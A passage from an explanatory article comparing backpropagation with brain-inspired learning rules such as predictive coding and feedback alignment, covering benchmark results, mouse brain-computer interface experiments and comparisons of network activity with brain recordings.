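The researchers give each hidden layer a small network, usually with two layers, that learns to predict the correct label from the hidden layer's activity. At each step, the slope of this small network measures how a change in the hidden activity would affect its prediction. The rule multiplies that slope by the error at the main network's output to get the hidden layer's error term. In a 32-layer network learning CIFAR-10, feedback that was both learned and nonlinear reached 85.36% accuracy, compared with 76.04% for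 fixed nonlinear feedback, 73.78% for learned linear feedback and 72.73% for fixed linear feedback.

The researchers also tested the rule on ImageNet with ResNet-32, a convolutional network, and ViT-Tiny, a small relative of the transformers used in language models:

| Method | ResNet-32 accuracy | ViT-Tiny accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation | 69.22% | 73.58% |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | 61.28% | 66.27% |
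| Direct feedback alignment | 44.20% | 0.72% |

These are large improvements over fixed feedback, but the networks had only three modules, and ordinary backpropagation trained the layers inside each one. The new rule therefore replaced backpropagation only between modules. Its accuracy falls further behind backpropagation's as the number of modules grows. On CIFAR-10, backpropagation reached 92.23% accuracy with ResNet-32, while the new rule reached 85.36% with four modules and 81.53% with sixteen.

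The small networks also have their own weight transport problem, because calculating their slopes means using their weights in reverse. This problem is smaller than the one the rule was meant to remove. Deeper versions give better feedback. Using four layers instead of two raised accuracy in the four-module test to 87.82%, but made the backward calculation slower than backpropagation's.

### Predictive coding in deeper and wider networks

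Rosenbaum's failure to train a six-layer predictive coding network on photographs was typical of early attempts. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) traced the difficulty to two causes. In a deep network, the energy is very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so the hidden values take a long time to settle. The network's initial activities can also vanish or explode from layer to layer. If each of 128 layers multiplied the activity by 1.1, it would grow about 200,000 times, while multiplying by 0.9 would shrink it to about a millionth.

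They fixed only the second problem, multiplying each layer's contribution by a constant that depends on the network's width and depth. This let them train networks with 128 layers, which reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST after five passes through the data and about 89% on a similar set of clothing images in fewer than 15. Neither task needs nearly that many layers, so the experiment is evidence that deep predictive coding can be stable, but it doesn't show whether the method can solve problems that require depth.

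Other work has used harder images. According to *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025), standard predictive coding did badly in deeper networks, but a modified version roughly matched backpropagation in a ten-layer one. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 13.23% of the test images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation.

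They did this by nudging the outputs instead of holding them at the target. This made little difference on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, but worked much better on a shrunken version of ImageNet. The best results came from comparing a nudge towards the target with a nudge away from it. A simpler version, with one nudge in a randomly chosen direction for each image, was competitive. It might suit a brain better, because a synapse would not have to compare two settled states.

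The estimate becomes exact as the nudge shrinks, which makes the closeness to backpropagation less surprising. The network shared weights across the image and sent errors back through the same weights that carried activity forward, and a brain is likely to do neither. But the result shows that a network can learn ImageNet by settling.

Wider layers also bring predictive coding closer to backpropagation. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) starts from the fact that in a linear network with one output, the settled energy is the ordinary loss divided by a number that depends on the weights. In the two-weight chain, this divisor is 1 + w2², or 5, which is why settling cut the energy from 0.5 to 0.1. If the weights are scaled correctly, the divisor approaches 1 as the layers get wider, and predictive coding's weight changes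 approach backpropagation's. The relative difference between the two gradients is roughly proportional to depth divided by width.

The proof covers only linear networks, but the researchers found nearly perfect gradient alignment in wide convolutional networks and small transformers. They suggest that the brain could achieve backpropagation this way, since the cortex has six layers and each neuron has 5,000 to 10,000 synapses. The comparison is rough, because the six layers don't process a signal one after another, and a signal from the eye passes through several areas of cortex.

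The main obstacle is the time the networks take to settle. The experiments lasted only 100 weight updates, and the deepest networks needed up to 100,000 settling steps for each update. Even at a millisecond per step, 100,000 steps would take 100 seconds before a synapse could change.

Scaling up predictive coding may also conflict with keeping its advantages. If predictive coding and backpropagation make the same weight changes in very wide networks, predictive coding loses the advantage that Song and colleagues attribute to changing activity before weights. Another advantage is faster escape from flat regions of the error landscape, but Innocenti and Bogacz's team found that it came with settings that became unstable as networks grew. They leave open whether another way of scaling the weights could avoid this.

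### Rules that skip the layered gradient

Some learning rules don't compute how each layer affects the final error. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses real data, such as a digit with its correct label, and the other uses false data, such as a digit with the wrong label. Each layer learns to be highly active for the real data and less active for the false data. No error has to travel between layers, but the network may have to try every label in turn to classify a new image.

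The nonlinear feedback study compared several of these rules on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Backpropagation | 81.36% |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | 78.62% |
| A separate local error for each layer | 76.08% |
| Forward gradient with local errors | 69.32% |
| Forward-forward, as originally reported | 59.00% |
| Forward-forward, in the same network as backpropagation | 27.68% |

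The forward gradient method calculates how the error changes along one random direction in the space of weights or activities. Like weight perturbation, it is noisy. Its score and the higher forward-forward score come from earlier papers that used other architectures, so the comparison is uneven. The researchers' own forward-forward test used the same learning rate as the other methods, which may not have suited it. The methods may therefore be able to score higher, but this task is far easier than ImageNet.

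Hebbian methods are at a similar stage. In *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) used a competitive Hebbian rule in the hidden layers and added weight perturbation only at the output, which removed most of the noise. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their networks were slightly less accurate than networks of the same design trained with backpropagation, but they resisted deliberately misleading images better and learned better from few examples.

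Inoue and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that Hebbian learning strengthens connections from pixels that are often active together, while the pixels that best distinguish one digit from another tend to lie along the edges of the strokes. They also note that researchers rarely test Hebbian networks on anything as complex as CIFAR-10, a modest benchmark by modern AI standards.

### Local learning in language models

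The largest language models said to learn locally have billions of weights, but "local" is used more loosely for them. Developers divide a model into blocks and stop the gradient at the boundaries between them. Each block learns from its own error, but the layers inside it still learn by backpropagation.

*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Laskin and colleagues, whose main experiments used models with about 6 million weights. Those models did not predict text as well as models trained with backpropagation on the same number of examples. The 2026 paper examines this gap in models with 125 million to 400 million weights.

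*SOLO* (2026) reports the largest such models so far, with 340 million to 2 billion weights. Their average accuracy on test questions was within one percentage point of that of models trained with backpropagation on the same amount of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020.

The main idea in *SOLO* is to have every block of a language model use the model's final readout, the part that turns its final activity into a prediction of the next piece of text. Earlier methods gave each block its own readout. Sharing the final readout gives each block an error signal closer to the one backpropagation would send. This improved the language models but not image classifiers, for which even a random readout worked nearly as well. A brain that used this method would need copies of the same readout weights in many places, which is another version of the weight transport problem.

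There is much less evidence from language for rules that are local at each synapse. Innocenti and Bogacz's team used predictive coding to train transformers to predict characters from a small collection of Shakespeare. They trained for only 100 updates, which is enough to compare gradients but not to produce a useful language model.

### Two explanations for the remaining gap

Perhaps these rules fall short because the brain does something else. They tend to improve as they become more like backpropagation, whether through smaller nudges, wider layers or more detailed feedback. The best results on large tasks also relied on features that brains probably lack, such as shared weights or backpropagation inside modules. Yet people learn to recognise thousands of objects and use language. The brain may have a better way of assigning credit, or evolution may have supplied so much useful structure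 that the brain has less to learn.

The alternative is that the rules are underdeveloped. Engineers have spent decades adapting architectures, starting weights and computer chips to backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad describe this as a "hardware lottery", in which the winning rule is the one that best suits the available machines. Current chips multiply large, dense tables of numbers efficiently in batches but handle scattered local updates poorly. The progress since 2018 fits this explanation, as does the success of the 128-layer networks, which needed only better scaling constants.

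Hardware is a better explanation for how slowly these rules run than for their mistakes. A faster chip would let researchers run more experiments, but it would not make one fixed feedback weight correct for both h = 1 and h = −1. New hardware may not eliminate the time spent settling, either. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether a physical device could run their version of predictive coding efficiently.

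It is also debatable whether a theory of the brain should have to pass engineering benchmarks, since children don't learn to see from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Bartunov and colleagues reply that people learn many complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution, so the brain must have a powerful general method of learning, and a model that can't learn hard tasks is missing something. This is a good reason to take a model's failures seriously, but success is weaker evidence, because a learning rule can be powerful enough for the brain without being the one the brain uses.

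A more decisive experiment would train a large network with a rule that is local at every synapse, without shared weights or feedback weights preset to match the forward ones, and tune that rule as much as backpropagation has been tuned. If the network still performed far worse than one trained with backpropagation, the rule's lack of development would be a much less convincing explanation.

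## What experiments in living brains show

Finding out which learning rule a brain uses takes experiments on animals. Any rule that reduces an error in small steps has some positive alignment with the gradient, so watching an animal improve isn't enough to identify the rule. A better test is to start with how each neuron contributes to the result, then check whether the neuron receives a signal that matches its contribution and whether its synapses change accordingly.

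### What a gradient would look like in a brain

Researchers rarely know how a particular neuron contributes to an animal's behavior. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the neuroscientist Valerio Francioni gives the example of recording someone's brain as they learn the piano. The recordings would show activity changing as the playing improves, but he still wouldn't know which neurons to alter to make the person play better.

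A brain–computer interface avoids this problem. The experimenter connects the activity of a few chosen neurons to a device, and so knows exactly how each neuron affects it. Suppose a dial shows the average activity of four neurons minus the average activity of four others. One extra unit of activity in a neuron raises the dial by ¼ if the neuron is in the first group and lowers it by ¼ if it is in the second. Suppose also that the dial is 2 below its target and the loss is half the squared gap. Following the gradient then means pushing each neuron in the first group up in proportion to 2 × ¼, or 0.5, and each neuron in the second group down by the same amount. A single signal broadcast to all eight neurons would push them in the same direction.

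Opposite signals in the two groups would therefore be evidence that neurons receive individual errors. But opposite signs alone don't establish that a brain follows the gradient, which also determines how large each signal should be and how the synapses should change afterwards. If the brain does something like backpropagation, errors should also reach neurons that affect the device only through other neurons.

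### Opposite signals for neighbouring neurons

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, gave six mice an interface of this kind. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the figures here come from the January 2025 preprint. Each mouse controlled a striped pattern on a screen with eight or ten pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation. Half of the neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle and the other half turned it away. The researchers assigned neurons to the two groups at random, and the groups were intermingled in the same patch of cortex. A mouse had 28 seconds to reach the target and earn a drop of sugar water, and the researchers set the difficulty so that it would succeed about half the time by chance.

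The mice learned over 14 days, mainly by quieting the "away" neurons. Meanwhile, the researchers measured activity at two points on each neuron's main dendrite, one near the cell body and one just below the branches that receive feedback. Activity at the two points usually rises and falls together, so the researchers fitted a line that predicted the size of each event at the far point from its size at the near one. They then studied the remainder, meaning the actual size minus the predicted size. If the line predicts 10 and the actual size is 12, the remainder is +2, and something other than the cell's own output has probably boosted the dendrite.

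These remainders depended on which group the neuron belonged to:

| | "Towards" neurons | "Away" neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern getting closer to the target | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Pattern getting further from the target | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The gaps between the groups are small, about 0.15 standard deviations. But the pattern appeared in all six mice, and it held when the researchers compared only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations. A broadcast signal would have moved both groups the same way.

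The researchers then switched on inhibitory cells in the top layer of the cortex, which suppress the far dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice barely learned. In the last six days they succeeded on 56% of trials, which was not reliably better than chance, while mice whose dendrites worked normally succeeded on 80%. This is the best evidence that the signals matter for learning, but in the recordings, switching on these cells also cut activity near the cell bodies by almost four fifths. The researchers recalibrated the interface to allow for the lower activity, but neurons that hardly fire may learn poorly even with a teaching signal.

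It is also unclear whether the signals drive learning at all. Extra input to the dendrite of a "towards" neuron could be part of how the mouse turns the pattern, and would then accompany improvement without causing any synapse to change. Francioni and colleagues say they can't yet distinguish these possibilities.

The signals also differed from backpropagation's errors because they followed the change in the error, not its size. Suppose the target is 90 degrees, and the pattern is either at 15 degrees and improving or at 75 degrees and slipping back. Both are short of the target, so backpropagation would push the "towards" neurons up in both cases, and harder at 15 degrees. In the experiment, the dendrites of these neurons were relatively boosted when the pattern was improving and relatively weak when it was slipping back.

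The results favour models that deliver a separate error or target to each neuron's dendrites, and they are hard to reconcile with a cortex that learns only from broadcast signals. They don't favour backpropagation over target propagation, since the researchers think a version of target propagation would also fit. They also don't show whether errors travel back from one area to another. Neurons not connected to the screen also showed the opposite signals if their activity resembled that of one group or the other. That might mean errors spread to neurons that influence the chosen neurons, or only that neurons with similar activity share similar inputs.

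### Changes away from the output neuron

Francioni's team recorded signals and activity, but not the connections between neurons. Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, measured connections too. They gave ten mice control of a motorised water spout through a single neuron in the motor cortex. The spout moved closer whenever the neuron was active enough. The researchers chose a different neuron each day, and the mice learned to control the spout within minutes. By the 40th trial, the chosen neuron's response was 2.2 times its size at the start of the session, while most of its neighbours had changed little.

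After each session, the researchers used light to activate 100 groups of ten neurons, one group at a time, and recorded which other neurons responded. They repeated this on consecutive days to map the local connections before and after learning. When two neurons became more active together during the task, the influence of one on the other also tended to grow. The correlation was only about 0.06, but with 82,000 pairings it was very unlikely to be chance. In the team's simulations, changes to connections within the motor cortex produced this kind of relationship, while changes to its inputs from elsewhere did not. So at least some of the learning probably took place in the motor cortex.

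Connections strengthened mainly among neurons that were active before the trial began, although the researchers had expected the strongest changes among neurons that were active just before the reward, when the spout was moving. In a simple model built from these measurements, strengthening the activity from before the trial was enough to push the chosen neuron over its threshold later in the trial.

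This looks like credit assignment through a chain of neurons, because the changes occurred some distance from the neuron that controlled the spout. A gradient might produce this pattern, since small changes early in the chain can have large effects later. But Daie and colleagues offer a second explanation, that these early neurons change more easily, perhaps because they respond more to neuromodulators. In that case, a broadcast signal could produce the same map without any neuron receiving its own error. The simulated networks learned by backpropagation through time, but this was a convenient way to train them and is not evidence of how the mice learned.

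### Two rules on one neuron

Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice and found that the rule for changing a synapse's strength depended on which dendritic branch it was on. In backpropagation, a connection's position on the receiving unit makes no difference.

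*Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which mice spent two weeks learning to press a lever when they heard a tone. One sensor lit up when a synapse received a chemical signal and another when the neuron became active. Synapses on the basal dendrites, near the cell body, strengthened if their input tended to arrive as the neuron fired, much as Hebb proposed. Synapses on the apical dendrites, which reach towards the surface of the brain, strengthened if they were active at the same time as nearby synapses. When the researchers stopped some neurons from firing, the basal synapses strengthened less but the apical ones were unaffected.

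This is a problem for any theory in which one formula governs every synapse on a neuron, but less so for the dendritic models of backpropagation, which already give the two sets of branches different jobs and learning rules. Hebbian learning on the basal dendrites also doesn't rule out error signals. If feedback made a neuron fire more whenever it ought to be more active, a synapse that responded only to that firing would still change in a useful direction. Wright and colleagues measured which synapses were active together, which doesn't reveal whether a teaching signal had influenced the activity. They also studied only one type of neuron in one brain area.

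Other experiments suggest that the division of labour within neurons varies. *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022) reports that after mice learned to fear a sound, neurons in their auditory cortex responded to it more strongly in their outermost apical branches but not in their basal ones. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity during associative learning* (2022) reports that fear learning changed responses in the dendrites and cell bodies of amygdala neurons differently, and that inhibition of particular parts of the neuron controlled the difference.

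In *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites*, mice learned to distinguish two directions of touch on their whiskers. The apical dendrites became more selective for both directions equally, although only one direction earned a reward. Repeated touches without the task had no such effect. These results are hard to explain with a purely Hebbian rule, under which exposure should have been enough, or with a rule that strengthens only the responses that lead to reward. An error signal for telling the directions apart could increase selectivity for both, but so could a general signal that touch had become worth attending to.

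### One event in the hippocampus

Some neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In 2017, Bittner and colleagues reported that a mouse's neuron could start firing at a particular spot after a single trial, through a process called behavioural timescale plasticity. The trigger was a plateau potential, a long burst of electrical activity that starts in the dendrites. It strengthened inputs that arrived seconds before or after it, even though the neuron wasn't firing when they arrived.

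If a mouse is running at 20 centimetres a second and one of its neurons has a plateau at the one-metre mark, a synapse that was active 1.5 seconds earlier, at 70 centimetres, can still strengthen. On the next lap the neuron starts firing before the mouse reaches the one-metre mark, so its activity predicts what is coming.

Hebbian and spike-timing rules can't easily explain this, since the gap was hundreds of times too long for them. The University of Chicago's *New rules for the game of memory* describes more hippocampal research that challenges the traditional view. Rules with eligibility traces fit much better. But the size of the change is unusual for gradient descent, which normally takes small steps because the slope is reliable only near the current weights.

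It is harder to determine what the plateau means. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* cites experiments in which feedback from the cortex supplied the hippocampus with targets for learning. The researchers built an artificial network on this principle, with dendrites that calculate errors much as they do in the model by Sacramento and colleagues. The network could assign credit across several layers, so signals of this kind can do more than store places. In a real hippocampus, however, a plateau might just mark a moment as worth remembering, without signaling an error to correct.

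### Cerebellar errors and dopamine

The clearest example of a teaching signal in the brain is in the cerebellum. Each Purkinje cell there receives about 100,000 or more ordinary inputs through parallel fibres, and one very powerful input through a climbing fibre. In the standard account, the climbing fibre fires when a movement goes wrong, and the parallel-fibre synapses that were active at the time weaken. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* argues that the climbing fibre signals the size of an error as well as its occurrence.

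If so, the weight change is an error times an input, as it is in backpropagation for the last layer of a network. This supports rules that learn from a specific error. It doesn't explain how hidden layers get their errors, though, because the climbing fibre brings the error straight to the Purkinje cell, so nothing has to travel back through that cell's outgoing connections.

Researchers disagree about the learning rule even in the cerebellum. Bouvier and colleagues have proposed that a synapse weakens only after two climbing-fibre signals, a spontaneous one that slightly disturbs the movement and a later one that signals an error. With only one of the two, the synapse strengthens or stays the same. Under this rule, the cerebellum would learn by trial and error, as in weight perturbation. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* notes that existing data on eye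 movements don't support the proposal and that it needs more experiments. The same pattern of firing in the same fibre could therefore serve two different learning rules, depending on how the synapse responds.

Dopamine is the best-studied broadcast signal. In recordings from monkeys, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons responded to unexpected juice. Once a cue reliably predicted the juice, the neurons responded to the cue instead, and their firing dipped if the juice failed to arrive. These responses match the pattern expected of a reward prediction error.

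These findings favour rules that combine eligibility traces with a global reward signal. They aren't evidence against gradients in general, because trial and error can follow a gradient on average using only a broadcast signal. A brain could also use both broadcasts and individual errors. Francioni and colleagues list dopamine, feedback from higher areas and activity in local circuits as possible sources of the signals in their mice's dendrites.

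### Telling the rules apart

Most of these results fit more than one learning rule. This is the identification problem, and a single synapse is enough to show it. Suppose its strength rises from 1 to 1.1 after an input of 1. Three rules could be responsible:

- Hebbian: a learning rate of 0.1, times an input of 1, times an output of 1.
- Error-based: a learning rate of 0.1, times an input of 1, times a wanted increase of 1 in the neuron's activity.
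- Reward-based: a learning rate of 1, times an eligibility trace of 0.5, times a reward prediction error of 0.2.

Each gives a change of 0.1. An experimenter could tell them apart by varying the output, the error and the reward independently, but in an animal these usually change together. Telling them apart is even harder when nobody knows the objective, because for any one set of weight changes, someone could invent an objective that those changes would improve.

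Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, investigated whether the problem is solvable even in principle. They trained 1,056 artificial networks with known learning rules and recorded measurements like those a neuroscientist might make. Two of the four rules were standard versions of gradient descent with backpropagation, which differ in how they choose the size of each step. The others were feedback alignment and information alignment, Kunin and colleagues' more reliable variant of the weight mirror. The team used each rule on 22 combinations of architecture and task, with 12 settings for each combination. The tasks included recognising photographs and identifying spoken words.

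From each layer they took summary statistics, such as averages and medians, of three things:

- The weights, which stand for synaptic strengths.
- The units' activities, which stand for firing rates.
- How strongly a layer's output responded to small changes in its input, which stands for experiments that stimulate one neuron and record from another.

They then trained a second program, a classifier, to guess the learning rule from how these statistics changed during training. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best classifier hardly ever confused one rule with another, and any one of the three measurements was enough. It could separate backpropagation from information alignment when the networks were about equally accurate, so it wasn't just detecting which networks had learned more. When classifiers made mistakes, they tended to mix up the two versions of backpropagation.

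The classifier also worked well on architectures that were not in its training data, which matters because no one would have a labelled example of a mouse's cortex to train it on. It did worse on new kinds of task, particularly when it was trained on networks that had learned with labels and tested on networks that had learned without them. This is a serious limitation because a brain probably learns mostly without labels.

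Real recordings are noisy and cover only a tiny fraction of the neurons. To imitate this, the researchers added random noise, hid most of the units and had the classifier distinguish feedback alignment from information alignment in one type of network. The weights were useful when the measurements were nearly perfect, but much less so with a little noise, and the responses to small changes in input were fragile too. The activities were the most robust. Nayebi and colleagues estimate that recordings from several hundred neurons, which existing methods can provide, might be enough.

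A few snapshots spread across the whole of training were also more informative than the same number taken close together, and a classifier that had learned only from the early part of training did poorly on the later part. This may explain why Kunin and colleagues had earlier been unable to distinguish between many kinds of learning rule by comparing networks with recordings from adult monkeys passively looking at pictures. Those monkeys had done most of their visual learning years before.

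The result is encouraging for experimenters, but identifying a brain's learning rule would be harder than this test. The classifier could only select one of four rules, all of which use feedback to send errors back from the output. It had no examples of predictive coding, equilibrium propagation or a reward broadcast, so it would misclassify recordings from a brain that used one of these. It also assumed that each network used a single rule throughout, but the experiments on dendrites suggest that one neuron can use two.

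Recent experiments come closer to providing the data needed to test for backpropagation. Daie's team typically tracked 481 neurons at a time, and both interface studies followed the same cells as the animals learned. But each covered only one area of the cortex, and such a test would have to follow errors through several.

Researchers have good evidence that brains use teaching signals and that the rules for changing synapses differ between regions, and even between branches of the same neuron. No experiment has shown or ruled out that the cortex as a whole follows a gradient. Experimenters could test this further by giving the neurons in a brain-computer interface unequal influence over the pattern they control. If one neuron moved the pattern five times as far as another, its teaching signal should be five times as strong if it follows a gradient, but equally strong for both neurons if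 it carries only the right direction. Experimenters could then look for signals of the predicted size in an area that affects the pattern only through those neurons.

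## Whether the learning rule changes what is learned

The argument that backpropagation makes artificial networks alien depends on the claim that different learning rules lead to different cognition. Researchers can test this claim without knowing which rule the brain uses, by training networks of the same architecture on the same task with different rules and comparing what they learn. Many of these studies compare the networks' activity with brain recordings to see which rule produces the closest match. Others test how the networks handle new examples.

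### How to compare two systems' activity

Researchers compare two systems by how each one's activity varies across the same inputs. They can't match the systems unit by unit, because a given unit in one network has no particular counterpart in another, let alone among the neurons that an electrode happened to reach.

Representational similarity analysis does this with pairs of inputs. Suppose a network's responses differ by 0.2 for a cat and a dog, 0.9 for a cat and a truck, and 0.8 for a dog and a truck. In a person's visual cortex, the same three differences are 0.5, 1.1 and 1.0. The values differ, but their order is the same, so the rank correlation between the two lists is 1. Unrelated lists would score about 0. With 720 pictures, there are 258,840 pairs to compare.

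Procrustes distance compares shapes. If each unit's activity is a coordinate, the activity at one moment is a point, and a whole recording is a cloud of points. The method centres two clouds, scales them to the same size, and rotates or reflects one until it fits the other as closely as possible. The distance is the mismatch that remains, measured as an angle:

distance = arccos( ⟨H, BQ⟩ / (|H| · |B|) )

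Here H is the table of the network's activity, B is the table of the brain's, and Q is the rotation that makes the angle smallest. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Two clouds of the same shape have a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is about 1.57, a right angle in radians. If a network's responses to four inputs form a square and a brain's responses form a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, the distance is about 0.32.

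Both measures can give a perfect score to systems that work differently. In the earlier cow example, a network that detected only horns would have the same pattern of activity on the training photographs as one that detected only grass, because horns and grass always appeared together. A close match is evidence that two systems group the tested inputs the same way, but they may use different features or learned algorithms.

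### Recordings from monkeys

In *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025) compared backpropagation through time with e-prop, which replaces the stored history with a fading trace at each synapse. They mainly used two sets of recordings. One came from the motor and premotor cortex of a monkey making 27 kinds of reaching movement through mazes. For this task, the artificial networks had to reproduce the electrical activity of seven of the monkey's muscles. The other set came from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to judge either motion or colour, depending on a cue.

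Training usually brings a network's activity closer to the recordings, so a learning rule could seem more brain-like just because its networks had learned more. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and Procrustes distance throughout training and compared equally accurate networks. E-prop typically needs more training to reach a given accuracy, but at equal accuracy its networks were about as close to the recordings as those trained by backpropagation through time. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result on the reaching task.

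The starting weights made a bigger difference than the rule. On the reaching task, Liu and colleagues multiplied the usual random starting weights by different amounts and measured the distance when the networks were about 80% accurate:

| Multiplier | Backpropagation through time | E-prop | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.529 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.407 | 0.467 |
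| 1.5 | 0.428 | 0.432 | 0.508 |

Changing the starting weights changed the distance by up to 0.063, while changing the learning rule changed it by at most 0.014. One reason may be that a network with large starting weights can often solve a task by slightly adjusting what its random connections already do, whereas a network with small starting weights has to build new features. By one mathematical summary of the trained connections, networks trained with different rules from similar starting weights were more alike than networks trained with one rule from different starting weights. Liu and colleagues report that architecture can also matter more than the rule.

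"About equally close" doesn't mean identical. There were only four runs for each setting, so a small difference between the rules could easily have gone undetected. When the networks were nearly perfect at the reaching task, the two rules did differ by more than the usual variation between runs. Liu and colleagues also split the recorded neurons into two groups and measured the distance between them, which shows how close a network could reasonably get:

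| Recordings | Between two groups of neurons | Backpropagation through time | E-prop | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 0.373 | 0.406 | 0.411 | 0.498 |
| Judging motion or colour | 0.704 | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.800 |
| A third set (Hatsopoulos) | 0.401 | 0.395 | 0.442 | 0.538 |

In the third set, backpropagation through time did as well as the monkey's own neurons, and e-prop was 0.047 further away, which is about a third of the improvement that backpropagation through time made over an untrained network. The results varied a lot between runs, so the gap may not be real, but it is a reason not to treat the two rules as interchangeable.

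Fifteen of the 16 inputs to the reaching networks came from the monkey's brain activity before it moved. Networks trained with either rule received these inputs, which could have made them all more brain-like and hidden some of the differences between them.

Evolutionary strategies, an older method, try many random changes to the weights (50 at a time in this study) and move towards the ones that work best. Node perturbation, also an older method, does something similar with the activity of individual units. At equal accuracy, both produced activity further from the recordings than e-prop or backpropagation through time did, so the learning rule can affect representations even when it doesn't affect accuracy. But we can't tell how much of the difference came from the methods themselves and how much from noise, which trying more than 50 random changes at a time would have reduced.

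### When two rules find different solutions

Liu and colleagues use a single unit that feeds back into itself to show how the starting weight can determine whether two rules agree. For example, suppose the unit receives inputs of 1, 1 and −2 over three steps, and its final activity should be 0. With a feedback weight of w, the final activity is:

h3 = w² + w − 2

This is zero when w is 1 and also when w is −2, so the task has two solutions. Backpropagation through time multiplies the error by the true slope, 2w + 1. The simplified e-prop in their analysis uses the second input instead, which is always 1. With small steps, the two rules end up here:

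| Starting weight | Backpropagation through time | Simplified e-prop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −3 | −2 | Falls without limit |

From a starting weight of −1, both rules eliminate the error on the same data, but the two trained units respond differently to new inputs. Given inputs of 1, 0 and 0, the unit trained by backpropagation through time outputs 4 and the other outputs 1. From a starting weight of 0, the two rules learn exactly the same thing, so what is learned depends on the combination of rule and starting weight.

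### A rule that came closer than backpropagation

Another learning rule may even produce more brain-like activity than backpropagation through time does. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* adapts its rule, in which small learned networks provide the feedback, to networks with loops, and compares their activity with the recordings from monkeys judging motion or colour. Among highly accurate networks, those trained with the new rule had a lower Procrustes distance from the recordings than those trained by backpropagation through time.

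If this result holds up, following the gradient exactly isn't the best way to get brain-like activity, at least on this task. But it is an average of three runs on one set of recordings. There was also little room for improvement, because in the test by Liu and colleagues, backpropagation through time was already within 0.017 of the distance between two groups of the monkeys' neurons.

The researchers also froze trained image networks and tested how well a simple classifier could read the correct label from each layer's activity. The classifier did better on the middle and later layers of networks trained with nonlinear feedback than on those of networks trained with related rules that used linear feedback, and the overall pattern across layers was closer to backpropagation's. The learning rule therefore changed the representations, but the networks whose labels were easier to read were also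 more accurate. The difference might have been smaller if the researchers had compared equally accurate networks, as Liu and colleagues did.

### Four rules and human brain scans

The evidence from human vision is much less reliable. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared networks with brain scans of three people looking at 720 photographs of objects. The networks had three convolutional layers. Some were trained on 8,000 small CIFAR-10 images using backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding or spike-timing-dependent plasticity, and others were left untrained. Surprisingly, the untrained networks matched V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, better than any of the trained ones.

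The networks differed in more than their learning rules. Their accuracy on new images ranged from 75.0% with backpropagation to 38.8% with feedback alignment. The feedback alignment and spike-timing networks started with weights about 2.4 times as large as the others, and the monkey study shows how much starting weights can matter. Backpropagation also trained the last layers of the predictive coding and spike-timing networks. Such mixtures are common. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing*, Lv, Gu and colleagues (2024) set out to compare a wide range of brain-inspired rules with brain recordings, and their Hebbian networks also have a final layer trained by gradients.

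*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) tested the same kinds of network and seemed to show a clear advantage for local rules. After one pass through the training data, networks trained with backpropagation had apparently lost 90% of their original match with V1, compared with 25% for predictive coding and 31% for spike timing. Leutenegger suggested that global error signals change early visual representations more than local rules do.

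Three months later, Leutenegger withdrew the claim because of a software defect. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity according to its average and spread. The networks trained by backpropagation and feedback alignment used averages stored during training, as intended. But the predictive coding and spike-timing networks recalculated them for every batch of test pictures, which removed the drift in activity that the study was trying to measure. With the defect fixed, the match with V1 fell over all of training by 0.040 for predictive coding, 0.031 for backpropagation and 0.018 for spike timing.

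Even the corrected figure is weak evidence about predictive coding as a learning rule. In this version of it, the first layer's weights had changed by only about 2% of their original size by the end of training, and the third layer's hadn't changed at all. The drop may have come mostly from the normalisation averages, though Leutenegger did not test this directly.

### Picture size and scaling

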